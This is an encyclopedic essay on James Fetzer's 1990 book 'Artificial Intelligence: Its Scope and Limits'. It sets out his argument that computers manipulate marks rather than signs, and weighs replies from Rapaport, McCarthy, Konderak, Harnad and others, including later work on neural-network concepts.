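# James H. Fetzer's "Artificial Intelligence: Its Scope and Limits" (1990)

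## The book and the model of mind it opposes

In his book *Artificial Intelligence: Its Scope and Limits* (1990), the American philosopher James H. Fetzer argues that human beings have minds because they use signs, which are things that stand for other things for whoever uses them. He argues that digital machines do not use signs in this sense, however well they manipulate the shapes in which people write signs down. He calls digital machines symbol systems and human beings semiotic systems ("semiotic" means having to do with signs). If he is right, the approach that dominated AI research when he wrote could produce useful machines but not minds, and it rested on a mistaken theory of human thought.

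Kluwer Academic Publishers published the 340-page book in Dordrecht in April 1990 as volume 4 of Studies in Cognitive Systems, a series Fetzer edited. It has nine chapters in three parts. Part I, "Metamentality", covers what AI is, how symbol systems differ from semiotic systems, and how theories of language and mentality compare. Part II, "Knowledge and Expertise", covers epistemology, including what knowledge is, how ordinary knowledge differs from scientific knowledge, and how much of either an expert system (a program that stores a specialist's knowledge) can hold. Part III, "Representation and Verification", covers schemes for storing knowledge in a machine and whether anyone can prove a program correct. Its last chapter returns to minds, bodies and machines. The case against machine minds is therefore mostly at the beginning and end of the book, and a reader could follow much of the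 middle without taking a side on it.

Fetzer came to artificial intelligence from the philosophy of science. He wrote his undergraduate thesis at Princeton under Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, and took his doctorate at Indiana University in 1970. He became a professor at the University of Minnesota Duluth in 1987 and the founding editor of the journal *Minds and Machines* in 1991. He later became known for promoting conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial.

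Fetzer set out to refute what he called the "standard conception", the view that all thinking is computational. On this view, the theory of computability, the branch of mathematics that determines which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, also determines the limits of thought. In response, Fetzer distinguishes systems in which signs are "significant for the users of a system" from systems in which they are "significant for use by a system". For example, the "12" on a pocket calculator's display may mean twelve eggs to the shopper who reads it, but on Fetzer's view it means nothing to the calculator.

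### The symbol-system hypothesis

Fetzer traced the standard conception to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, two founders of AI. They stated their hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), published in March 1976. In an earlier essay, *Signs and minds* (1988), Fetzer wrote that perhaps no other view of AI's theoretical foundations was as widely accepted as this hypothesis, and he cited the textbook author Elaine Rich, who had described it as central to AI research.

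Newell and Simon build their definition from the bottom up. Symbols are physical patterns. Several of them in some physical relation, such as one standing next to another, make up an expression. The system holds a collection of expressions at any moment, together with processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. A physical symbol system is then a machine that produces, over time, a changing collection of such structures. It also exists in a world of objects wider than the expressions themselves, and two further notions connect the expressions with what they are about:

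- An expression *designates* an object when having the expression gives the system a hold on that object: the system can act on it, or can let its own behaviour depend on it.
- A system can *interpret* an expression that designates a process when having the expression enables it to run that process.

A file name on an ordinary computer designates in this sense, because a machine that has the name can open or erase the file. A line of program code can be interpreted, because the machine can do what the line specifies. Newell and Simon add some conditions of completeness. A symbol can designate any expression, each process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it, and there are processes for creating and changing any expression. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. Newell and Simon noted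 that all general-purpose computers strongly resemble such a system, and they did not present it as a new kind of machine.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Both adjectives matter to Fetzer's objection. Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system that exhibits general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. This includes human beings, so the hypothesis is about people as well as computers. They use "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to exhibit general intelligence, not that every computer is already intelligent. "General intelligent action" means action with the same scope of intelligence as human action, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within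 some limits of speed and complexity.

In Newell and Simon's history of their idea, logicians first made progress by setting meaning aside. They treated logic as a game played with meaningless tokens under purely formal rules, and Turing's mathematical model of a computing machine kept that character. Designation is supposed to bring meaning back in, but Newell and Simon define it wholly in terms of access, meaning what the system can do to the designated object or because of it. Fetzer disagrees with the standard conception about whether such access makes a pattern stand for something *for the system*.

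Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis claims that being a symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for intelligent action, and the sufficiency claim is harder for Fetzer to refute. If human beings think without being symbol systems, the necessity claim is false. But Newell and Simon define intelligent action by behaviour, and they say we can recognise it by its effects whether or not a human being performs it. A reader could therefore agree with Fetzer that nothing means anything to a digital machine and still expect such a machine to act intelligently in Newell and Simon's sense. To refute the sufficiency claim, Fetzer also needs the premise that genuine intelligence requires a mind.

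The two sides also differ about what kind of evidence counts. Newell and Simon compare their hypothesis with the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short general statements that guide what scientists look for. They hold that only evidence about the natural world can count scientifically for or against it, though they knew that some people rejected it on philosophical grounds. Fetzer's objection is largely philosophical. He starts with an account of what a sign is and considers whether the machines fit it.

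### The Basic Model

Fetzer also calls the view he opposes the "Basic Model" of AI. According to a *Book review* of the volume, this is the proposition that minds are to brains what programs are to computers, and Fetzer argues that it is flawed. The analogy was attractive because of its consequences. One program can run on very different machines, so a mind might in principle run on something other than a brain. Psychologists could study the program without studying the brain. And a computer running the right program would actually think rather than merely resemble a thinker.

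Many people held similar views, and William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who argued with Fetzer for many years, collected statements of them in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*. In 1960, the psychologist George Miller and his co-authors wrote that a plan is, for an organism, essentially what a program is for a computer. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1985 that cognition is a type of computation. The philosopher John Searle, who opposed the computer model, summed it up in 1990 as the idea that the mind is the program and the brain is the hardware.

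Rapaport himself thinks these statements too strong. His essay answers a paper Fetzer published in 2011, not the 1990 book, but the distinction he draws applies to both. He separates the claim that cognition *is* computation, so that the brain works by computing, from the claim that cognition is *computable*, meaning that some algorithm, or more likely a family of algorithms, would produce the same behaviour. He defends the second claim and leaves it to neuroscience to find out how brains work. He mentions an argument by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini that the trains of electrical spikes in groups of neurons are not strings of digits, in which case the brain would not be computing. Rapaport replies that, even so, a different mechanism in a different material might compute the functions whose outputs those neurons produce.

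This weaker claim drops the Basic Model as a description of human beings. This is a partial concession to Fetzer, but it still leaves room for machine minds, which he most wants to rule out. Rapaport holds that anything that carries out the computations for cognition would, to that extent, really think. Even a completely successful argument that human brains do not run programs would therefore not rule out machine minds. Fetzer needs a separate argument that running a program could never amount to thinking, and it has to come from his theory of signs.

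### The Turing test, the Chinese Room and the Korean Room

The book's first chapter, *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (1990), starts with the name of the field. Fetzer finds the word "artificial" fairly easy to explain. It means that a thing came about through human design and manufacture rather than through biology or evolution. An artificially intelligent thing is one that has intelligence as a result of that process. Intelligence is harder to explain, and the chapter considers three well-known ways of deciding whether something has it.

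Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a human and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry explains that Turing wanted to replace the question of whether a machine can think with whether a machine's use of language can be indistinguishable from a human's. He thought the original question too meaningless to discuss. The test has the great merit that people can carry it out, and it does not favour any particular material or design.

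The Turing test covers only a machine's outputs in response to its inputs. Fetzer calls this kind of likeness *simulation*. He uses *replication* for a system that reaches the same results by the same or similar processes, and *emulation* for one that is also made of the same kind of material. A machine that passes the Turing test has simulated a human speaker but may not have replicated one, and Fetzer's thesis is about replication. A defender of Turing can answer that we judge one another's minds by behaviour too, and the book's last chapter has a section on this problem of other minds.

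Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is a thought experiment in which someone behaves as if he understands Chinese but does not. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of English instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in characters that, unknown to him, are questions. By following the instructions, he passes out characters that are correct answers. In a 1999 summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wrote that the program enables the person in the room to pass the Turing test for understanding Chinese, even though he understands none of it.

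Searle uses this scene to argue that no program is enough, by itself, for understanding. A program consists only of formal rules for handling symbols, but minds also have content, since their thoughts are about things. The man in the room has everything the program could give a computer, and he gets no content from it.

Fetzer's thesis agrees with that conclusion, and his distinction fits the scene well. The characters are signs for the people outside, but for the man inside they are only marks, shapes he can recognise and sort but that stand for nothing to him. The two philosophers differ over what is missing. Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain, which he attributes to its biological structure. Rapaport (1987), in *A Computational Theory of Natural-Language Understanding*, complained that Searle never specified what those powers are. Fetzer defines a mind as a system for which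 things can stand for other things, without mentioning biology. He at least names the missing element, but he still has to explain what it is for a thing to stand for something for a system.

One well-known answer to Searle is to put the program in a robot with a camera and an arm, so that it can see and point to what it talks about. Searle replied that the camera would only send him more symbols to manipulate. Rapaport answered that if semantics requires a link between inner symbols and the outside world, humans need that link too, and they also have only inner representations to work with. So, he argued, either the link is possible for both humans and computers, or meaning is better understood as a relation among inner representations, in which case semantics is itself a kind of symbol manipulation and a computer can have it.

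The Korean Room, which belongs to this side of the dispute, concerns a Korean professor of English literature who knows no English, just as Searle knows no Chinese. He has read Shakespeare only in excellent Korean translations and writes about the plays in Korean. His articles are translated into English, and scholars abroad come to regard him as an authority. It would be odd to deny that he understands Shakespeare. The case is meant to show that not knowing the language of the answers does not settle whether they come from understanding.

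In *Can semantics be syntactic?*, Jahren (1990) credits the Korean Room to Rapaport and treats it as an objection to Searle. The Korean Room most likely comes from Rapaport's essay *Syntactic semantics* (1988), in which he argues that the semantics needed for natural language is mere symbol manipulation and so is available to AI systems. Fetzer would have known the essay well, because it appeared directly before "Signs and Minds" in *Aspects of artificial intelligence* (1988), the first volume of his own series.

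The example is a weak answer to Fetzer because the professor already has a language. Korean words stand for things for him, and translators translate his results. He is already a semiotic system, so his success cannot show that a system for which nothing stands for anything could come to understand a play. Jahren, who defends Searle, similarly objects that Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only because they assume the foundations of "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

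Rapaport's better evidence, though limited, is the program he was developing alongside the argument. It reads English sentences and stores them in a semantic network of nodes joined by labelled links. Suppose it reads "John is a bachelor", "bachelors are unmarried" and "no women are bachelors". To define "bachelor", the program would look for the stored propositions from which most of the others follow, and "bachelors are unmarried males" would rank near the top. Rapaport distinguishes a node's external meaning, which is the user's interpretation of it, from its internal meaning, which is the system's own interpretation and consists in the node's place in the network. This is very close to Fetzer's distinction between signs that are significant for a system's users and signs that are significant for the system. Rapaport thinks the network's structure is enough to make some signs significant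 for the system, whereas Fetzer thinks a network of marks is still only marks, however dense its links.

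## Signs, marks and the argument that digital machines lack minds

Fetzer holds that a network of marks becomes a network of signs only when the marks stand for something to the system that contains them. He took his account of what this involves from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and logician who helped found the modern theory of signs.

### Peirce's theory of signs

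Peirce wrote in about 1897 that a sign stands "to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". It does so by producing another sign in that person's mind, which he called the interpretant. In a 1907 passage that Rapaport quotes, Peirce added that the three-way relation between the sign, the object it stands for and the interpretant does not break down into relations between pairs.

In 2008 Fetzer gave the example of a red traffic light, which stands for braking, stopping completely and waiting for green to people who know the rules of the road. The lit lamp is the sign, and the required stop is its object. The interpretant is the effect on the driver. This could be the thought that she has to stop or simply the movement of her foot, since Peirce counted feelings and exertions, as well as further signs, as interpretants. The lamp stands for its object only in a certain respect, since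 it concerns what to do at this junction now, not the fine for driving through. Peirce sometimes called this respect the "ground" of the sign, a word Fetzer's critics find ambiguous.

Peirce also distinguished three kinds of sign by how they are connected with their objects:

- An *icon* resembles its object. The outline of a deer on a warning sign is an icon of a deer.
- An *index* is a cause or an effect of its object. Skid marks are an index of hard braking.
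- A *symbol* is connected with its object by habit or convention. A red light is a symbol, because red does not look like stopping and does not physically stop a car.

Fetzer pointed out in a 1994 paper that one thing can be more than one kind of sign. For an electrician testing the junction, the same red lamp is an index of current in the circuit.

Peirce's "symbol" is much narrower than Newell and Simon's, which covers any physical pattern that their kind of machine can manipulate. *People Are Not Machines* (Setzer, 2001), a review of Fetzer's later collection *Computers and Cognition*, quotes Fetzer's warning that symbol systems and systems that use Peirce's symbols "are not the same thing".

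### Types of mind and the mistake test

Fetzer based three types of mind on Peirce's three kinds of sign, then added two higher types. A Type I semiotic system can use icons, a Type II system can also use indices, and a Type III system can also use symbols. Type IV systems can reason, which means arranging signs into arguments, and Type V systems can use signs to criticise other signs. Fetzer called this last ability "metamentality", hence the title of Part I. On this scale, a system can have a mind without having a language. A deer that runs from the smell of smoke, for example, has a mind because it treats the smell as an index of fire.

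The scale also leaves room for artificial minds. Konderak (2015), in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*, quotes Fetzer's definition of a semiotic system from page 31 of the 1990 book: one that can create or use signs, a capability that "may be either naturally produced or artificially contrived". Fetzer therefore does not rule out machine minds by definition. He has to show that digital machines, as such, fail to meet a definition that some other artefact could meet.

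Fetzer proposed the ability to make mistakes as a general test of whether a system has a mind. To make a mistake, a system has to take something to stand for what it does not stand for. Only a system for which things stand for other things can do that, so a mere machine can malfunction but cannot make a mistake.

A driver who sees a red shop sign through the rain, takes it for a traffic light and brakes has made a mistake. Suppose an engineer puts a light sensor with a red filter by the road, so that red light closes a switch. The shop sign closes the switch too, but the sensor has done what it was built to do. If there is a mistake, the engineer made it by assuming that only traffic lights would be red. If the switch jams, the sensor malfunctions. Neither the sensor's response to the shop sign nor the jam gives us a reason to think that red stands for anything for the sensor.

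John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected in his review of the book that programs that reason with defaults do make mistakes. Such a program draws the conclusion that normally holds and withdraws it when given an exception. If the user enters that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety can fly. If the user then adds that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws that conclusion. The conclusion was false even though nothing in the program or the hardware had broken, so "malfunction" is the wrong word for the error.

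Fetzer could reply that "Tweety can fly" is false only as people read it, so the mistake exists only for them. But this reply assumes that the program's marks mean nothing to the program, and the test is supposed to help us find out whether they do. The test gives a clear answer for the sensor, which was hardly in doubt, but does little to settle the disputed cases.

### The argument in premises

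In the second chapter of the 1990 book, Fetzer compares the symbol-system hypothesis with his own semiotic-system hypothesis and then turns to humans and machines. The step-by-step argument that later critics answer comes from his foreword to the 2001 collection. He called it the "static difference" between computers and minds, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers manipulate marks according to the marks' shape, size and relative position.
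2. These features of the marks have causal effects on computers, but they do not stand for anything for the computers.
3. Minds work by using signs that stand for other things, in some respect, for those minds.
4. Therefore, computers are not semiotic systems.
5. Therefore, computers do not have minds.

The conclusions follow if the third premise covers all possible minds, not just human ones, and Fetzer's definition of a mind as a semiotic system guarantees that it does. The definition also limits what he has proved. Fetzer (2004), in *Peirce and the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, allows that digital computers can be "intelligent machines" without minds.

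Rapaport accepts the first premise but thinks it is incomplete, because computers also manipulate marks according to other relations among the marks. For example, a program can follow a link from one stored item to another wherever the two items are in memory. Fetzer could add this to his premise without harming his argument.

The premise that minds use signs looks equally safe, but it raises a difficult question about brains. A nerve cell responds to chemical and electrical signals from other cells and has no more access to traffic law than a transistor does. If meaning in a brain is compatible with physical causes acting on physical patterns, Fetzer has to explain why meaning in a computer is not. His argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, particularly its claim that the marks stand for nothing for the computer.

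McCarthy complained that pages 50 to 52 of Fetzer's 1990 book contain no argument for excluding machines, and said that icons and indices are easy to add to a program. A program can store an icon, such as a street map, whose parts are related as the streets are, or an index, such as a thermometer reading, which is an effect of the temperature. Fetzer could answer that the map is an icon for the programmer and only an arrangement of marks for the program, but he would need a reason for saying so.

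The pages McCarthy cites cover the passage in which Fetzer states the two hypotheses. Fetzer discusses how they apply later, in "What about Humans and Machines?", which begins on page 52. McCarthy's complaint could therefore be fair to the pages he cites without settling whether the chapter has an argument. Fetzer gives his clearest reason for holding that digital machines lack minds in his later papers, where he writes that computers lack a "grounding relationship" between their marks and what the marks stand for.

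### The missing grounding relation

Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, reproduces the two diagrams with which Fetzer explained this idea. The diagram of a semiotic system is a triangle in which a causal relation connects a sign with its user, an interpretant relation connects the user with the thing the sign stands for, and a grounding relation connects that thing with the sign. In the diagram of a computer, an input replaces the sign, a program the user, and an output the thing. The causal and interpretant sides remain, but the grounding side is missing.

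Rapaport objects that Fetzer's diagrams leave too much unexplained. Fetzer does not make clear whether being grounded by a thing differs from standing for it. He describes the interpretant relation as involving all three parties but draws it between two. And the marks a computer works with include much stored information as well as its input.

The second diagram also misplaces what the marks are supposed to stand for. When a Waymo driverless taxi stops at a red light, its input is a camera image and its output is a command to the brakes. If the image stands for anything, it stands for the red light outside the car, and the red light stands for a duty to stop. The braking command is more like the movement of a human driver's foot, which Peirce would have counted as an interpretant, not as what the sign stands for. So the missing line between input and output does not show that the car lacks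 a connection with the light.

Konderak distinguishes two meanings of "grounding". Peirce's ground is the respect in which a sign stands for its object. In AI research, grounding means connecting a system's symbols with their meanings without relying on an outside interpreter. Konderak thinks Fetzer has the second meaning in mind, and he argues that a machine can acquire this kind of grounding. He imagines a scientist who makes an exact replica of a person, including the words in its head. At first the words refer to nothing, because the replica has never dealt with the things they name, but they come to refer after it has lived among those things for a while. Konderak suggests that the same could happen to a computer that someone has filled with symbols and then connected to cameras and motors.

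Fetzer offered a test for whether something is a sign for a system. It must be able to affect the system's behaviour, and the fact that it stands for something must make a difference to what the system does or would do. In a 1997 paper he added that the behaviour must change *because* the signal stands for something else for the system. The light sensor fails this test, since its switch would close even if red had never stood for anything. The driver passes because she would respond differently to the same lamp if the government announced that red would mean "go" from Monday.

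The taxi is harder to classify. Its response depends on more than the colour of the light, because it has to work out which lane the light controls, whether another vehicle is in the way and whether it has already entered the junction. If engineers changed its rules, it would respond differently to the same red light. But the engineers, not the car, would have noticed that the law had changed. Fetzer could say that the meaning made a difference to them and that they then altered the machine. The strength of that answer depends on how much the car could learn for itself. A car that could read the announcement and revise its own rules would be much closer to the driver, and the mark argument does not rule out such a car.

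*Machine mentality and the nature of the ground relation* (Whobrey, 2001) also starts from Fetzer's theory of minds and re-examines the ground relation. Whobrey discusses a position he calls "mild AI", which holds that a machine may have a kind of mentality. This middle position fits Fetzer's scale of types well, because a machine might use indices even if it did not use symbols as people do.

### From "do not" to "could not"

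Rapaport has a simpler objection to the second premise. Fetzer writes that the marks *do not* stand for anything for computers. That may be true of the computers built so far, but it leaves open whether marks *could* stand for something for a better one. To rule out machine minds, Fetzer needs the stronger claim that they could not, which Rapaport thinks is false.

His case against it rests on syntactic semantics, the theory behind the network program in which "bachelor" got its meaning from its place among other words. One of the theory's three principles, familiar from his answer to Searle, is that people, like computers, have only inner representations to work with. When either a driver or a computer with a camera detects a red light, a causal chain connects the lamp to the inner pattern.

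Another principle explains how semantics could be symbol manipulation. Rapaport uses "syntax" broadly, for relations among the members of a single set, such as a set of marks. Semantics concerns relations between two sets, usually words and the things they mean. But if a system has inner marks for both the words and the things, all these marks belong to one set, and the relations between them are syntactic. An English dictionary similarly explains English words by relating them to other English words. A taxi could hold one mark for the phrase "red light" and another that its camera produces when it detects a red light at a junction, and a link between the two would give the phrase its meaning inside the system.

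The last principle addresses the worry of a regress. We understand one thing in terms of another that we already understand, and this has to stop somewhere. Rapaport thinks it stops when a system understands a domain in terms of the domain itself, by getting used to how its parts are related.

Rapaport gives a plausible account of how a computer could reproduce the relations among meanings, but he does not show that getting used to the relations among marks amounts to understanding anything. Fetzer can still hold that the marks are only marks, but he cannot treat the fact that the links among them are syntactic as proof that those links don't amount to understanding.

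### Three arguments that computers are semiotic systems

Rapaport supports his theory with three arguments. The shortest, which he credits to Lorenzo Incardona, starts from the premise that a semiotic system is anything that carries out a process mediating between a mark and its interpretant. Algorithms describe processes that mediate between inputs and outputs, and computers carry out algorithms, so computers are semiotic systems.

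This argument proves too much, because it also applies to a pocket calculator, which carries out algorithms too. Rapaport agrees that a calculator that finds greatest common divisors does not understand what it is doing. The argument also treats any output as an interpretant of the input, but for Peirce an interpretant must be related to the same object as the original sign. If someone enters 9 and 12 and the calculator displays 3, the 3 is the answer to a problem about 9 and 12, not another sign for them.

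Rapaport has good grounds for applying Peirce's theory to things other than people. In a definition from 1908, Peirce wrote that a sign has an effect "upon a person", then explained that he had added these words only because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. According to *Peirce and Formalization of Thought*, Peirce regarded some machines as literally thinking, although he did not believe they could think in a fully human way. Fetzer may disagree with Peirce on this point, but he cannot rely on Peirce's authority for excluding machines.

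Rapaport takes a better argument from Albert Goldfain, about a program that learns to count. As it counts, the program creates its own marks, such as b4532, b182 and b9000, and keeps them in order. Someone who does not know the order cannot interpret these marks, but the program can do arithmetic with them and match them to ordinary numerals, such as b4532 to 1 and b182 to 2. Goldfain concludes that, for the program, the marks stand for numbers.

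In Fetzer's calculator example, the numerals mean something to the shopper and nothing to the machine. Goldfain's case is the reverse, because the user cannot read the marks and only the program uses them. It matters more that the program made each mark while counting actual things, which connects the mark with something beyond the other marks. The fact that the user cannot read them proves little by itself, since a scrambled file is unreadable too. Rapaport adds that a program with enough background knowledge of arithmetic could explain what a greatest common divisor is and how it had found one, as a student can. Fetzer would have to say what the student has that such a program lacks.

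Rapaport's last argument answers Fetzer's traffic-light example. He grants that storing the rules of the road is not enough. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could store and retrieve such rules, but he thinks nobody would say that they stood for anything for Watson. He contrasts this with computers that use the rules to drive, citing the vehicles that had succeeded in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles sponsored by an American military research agency. He concludes that for computers like these a red light can stand for stopping.

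Today's driverless taxis make this argument stronger than it was when Rapaport published it in 2012, because they deal with real traffic lights among other road users every day. They meet most of the behavioural conditions in Fetzer's account. A taxi is disposed to stop at red lights in a wide range of circumstances, and what it does depends on what else it has detected. It is still reasonable to doubt that the light means anything to the taxi, because a human driver wants to get home alive and knows that other people are relying on her to stop, whereas the taxi stops because its makers and passengers want those things. But Fetzer's definition of a semiotic system does not mention wanting, so this objection adds a condition to his theory.

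### Concepts inside neural networks

The computers Fetzer discussed in 1990 mostly ran rules that programmers had written. Many current systems are neural networks, which acquire their behaviour by adjusting very large numbers of internal connections during training. No programmer decides which internal pattern will correspond to which idea, so researchers have to look for the patterns after training.

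Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model (a neural network that learns from text and produces more text). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", internal features associated with Texas became active. When the researchers replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

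This is a problem for the view that a machine's marks are significant only for its users. No user reads the Texas features, and the people who trained the model did not put them there by hand. They matter because of how the rest of the network uses them, and changing them changes the answer as one would expect if they stood for a state. By Fetzer's behavioural test, that is evidence for treating them as signs for the system.

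This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a feature can track something without meaning it. A tree's rings track its age, but they do not stand for its age for the tree. The Texas features do more than tree rings, since the network uses them to reach an answer. But the model learned about Texas from text, so its features could be tracking how people write about Texas. Harnad, in *Vector Grounding?*, argues that words can mean something *to* a language model only if it can recognise and handle the things in the world that at least a minimal set of its words refer to. A system confined to text stays in what he calls the "dictionary-go-round". He thinks a language model that was also a robot, able to learn and act for itself, would have a chance.

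On Harnad's view, the driverless taxi has something that a text-only model lacks, because the taxi recognises a red light and stops, even if it cannot explain anything. The model can only explain in detail what a red light means. Engineers can combine the two abilities, so Harnad's objection applies to one way of building machines, not to digital machines in general.

Combining them would still leave a problem with error. Suppose the combined system takes a picture of a traffic light on the back of a lorry for a real one, and stops. Its internal pattern for "red light" is active, but there is no red light. To call this a mistake, we have to say that the pattern was supposed to respond only to real lights. The engineers intended that. If their intention is the only standard, the system has failed them as the roadside sensor failed its engineer. If the system can discover for itself that the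 light was a picture and respond differently next time, the standard begins to look like its own.

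## Computation, representation and habit as theories of mind

If a machine is to have its own standard for when its "red light" pattern is active in error, something about the machine has to settle what the pattern means. Fetzer (1990), in *Theories of Language and Mentality*, the third chapter of his book, compares three accounts of what that could be. He approaches the question through language, partly because many people assume that we think in language and partly because computers run on software that people write in one. In *Language and mentality*, a 1989 paper that makes the same comparison, he matches each theory of mind with a branch of the study of signs:

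- *Syntax* concerns the relations of signs to one another. It goes with the computational theory, on which thinking is the running of a program that handles marks according to their form.
- *Semantics* concerns the relations between signs and what they stand for. It goes with the representational theory, on which thinking is operating on inner representations that have content.
- *Pragmatics* concerns the relations between signs and their users. It goes with the dispositional theory, Fetzer's own, on which meaning lies in a system's habits, skills and tendencies to behave.

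Fetzer presents the theories as alternatives, but the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the first two together. In a 1980 paper reprinted in Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*, Fodor explains that, on the representational theory, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in some relation to an inner representation with that content. The content can vary (one may think that Sam is melancholy), and so can the relation (one may hope or doubt that Marvin is). The computational theory adds Fodor's "formality condition", under which mental processes depend only on the form of representations, not on their truth or reference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he thought that these representations are structured much like sentences and belong to an inner code, his "language of thought".

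### Form and content

The formality condition implies that, if the thinker and the relation stay the same, two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. So within one thinker, the same form always has the same content. Fetzer objects that the computational theory depends on an extremely implausible account of how form relates to content.

Ordinary language seems to support Fetzer. The sentence "she waited by the bank" is one form with two possible contents, while "sofa" and "couch" are two forms with the same content. Fetzer considers adding a "parsing criterion" to the theory but, as Setzer reports, finds the result no more plausible. Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, can separate the two readings of "I saw the man with the telescope", which have different structures, but not those of the bank sentence, which have the same structure.

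Fodor has a good answer to these examples, because his condition applies to inner representations and not to English words. Someone thinking of a river bank may have a different inner symbol from someone thinking of a bank that lends money. Synonyms are not a problem either, because the condition rules out a single form having two contents but allows different forms to share a content.

It is harder to explain why an inner symbol has the content it has. Fodor describes a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions about imaginary blocks and simulated moving them on request. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks existed, and the program ran just as well as it would have with real ones. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He takes the example to show that psychologists can study mental processes without studying the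 thinker's surroundings. But the example also helps Fetzer, because if the program would process its marks in the same way whatever they were about, their form does not settle what they are about. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that form is all there is to content, though Fodor's condition does not require that view.

### Where definitions run out

The representational theory assumes that inner representations already have content, so it needs an account of where that content comes from. Fetzer thinks the theory has much to recommend it, but that it works only for words we can explain with other words, and those explanations eventually end in undefined words.

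"Drizzle" means light rain. Rain is water that falls from clouds in drops, and water is a clear liquid that makes things wet. "Wet" means covered or soaked with water or some other liquid, which takes us back to "water". A larger dictionary would only make the circle larger. We can break the circle by leaving "wet" undefined, but then the other words depend for their meaning on a word nobody has explained.

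If English is translated into a language of thought, the word "wet" may mean what the inner symbol WET means, but something still has to give WET its meaning. Fodor thought that people are born with the basic symbols of this language. That could explain why nobody has to learn them, but not why one of them means *wet* rather than *cold*. He later proposed that a basic symbol means what causes it in the right way, as wet things cause WET. This is a serious answer to the regress, and it suits machines fairly well because a moisture sensor can supply a causal link.

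Another possible answer is that a word gets its meaning from its inferential links with other words. Wet things are not dry, for example, and rain makes things wet. Fetzer replied, as quoted by Setzer, that such a network "cannot resolve the underlying difficulty of fixing the meaning of primitive language". Rapaport disagrees, because he holds that a system can come to understand a network just by getting used to it.

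### Habits, skills and dispositions

Fetzer's own answer is that primitive words get their meaning from what their users can do and tend to do. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one without ever showing it, as sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. A child who knows what "wet" means can tell wet socks from dry ones by touch, fetches a towel when someone spills a drink, and does not sit on a bench after hearing that it is wet. She can do all this without a definition, so the regress of definitions ends there.

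However, the word "wet" isn't tied to any single action. On a hot day the child might sit on the bench *because* it is wet. Fetzer (2011), in *Minds and Machines*, writes that the way signs affect behaviour depends on a person's existing motives, beliefs, ethics, abilities and capabilities. The meaning of "wet" for the child is therefore a pattern of things she would do in different circumstances, given what else she wants and believes.

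Konderak objects that Fetzer's test for signs sounds like behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. The test is whether a thing's standing for something affects what the system does or would do. Konderak thinks that including dispositions as well as actual behaviour does not remove the difficulty, and he cites a 1963 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. If such people are possible, being in pain cannot simply be a tendency to wince and groan.

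Fetzer can avoid behaviourism because his dispositions involve motives and beliefs, which are themselves mental. But if what the child does when she hears "wet" depends on everything else in her mind, an observer cannot infer what the word means to her from her behaviour, which makes the test much harder to apply to a machine.

### Could a machine have the right habits?

Every physical object has dispositions. For example, a tumble dryer with a moisture sensor tends to keep turning while the clothes are wet. We would not say that it knows what "wet" means, but it is hard to say what it lacks except more dispositions of the same general kind. A household robot might have more of these, such as tendencies to fetch towels, avoid wet floors and warn people about them.

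Konderak thinks that some existing programs already have enough. His example is a family of artificial agents with three layers. One controls sensors and motors, another links what the agent perceives to its symbols, and the top one stores its beliefs in a network and reasons with them. When told something, such an agent adds to or reorganises its beliefs, and may then answer or act. Konderak argues that words affect both the agent's behaviour and its internal structure, as Fetzer requires.

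A dispositional theory does not rule out inner symbols, either. *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), a blog post about theories of belief, suggests that a system may get the dispositions that make up a belief by manipulating representations. If so, a digital machine could get the right habits by manipulating marks, and Fetzer's theory of meaning would give him no reason to deny it a mind. He would have to rely on his argument that the marks don't stand for anything for such a machine.

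Fetzer was not entirely consistent about how much to rule out for machines. In the conclusion of the 1989 paper, which Setzer quotes from a later reprint, he wrote that human beings and digital machines may be "different sorts of semiotic systems". He later made the much stronger claim that digital machines are not semiotic systems at all. In 2011 he allowed that future connectionist machines, which use networks of neuron-like nodes, might have the mental capabilities of human minds, though he warned that meanings and minds depend on bodies and on what those bodies can do. Most of today's neural networks are connectionist systems that run on digital computers, so they belong both to the kind of machine he ruled out and to the kind he thought might have such capabilities.

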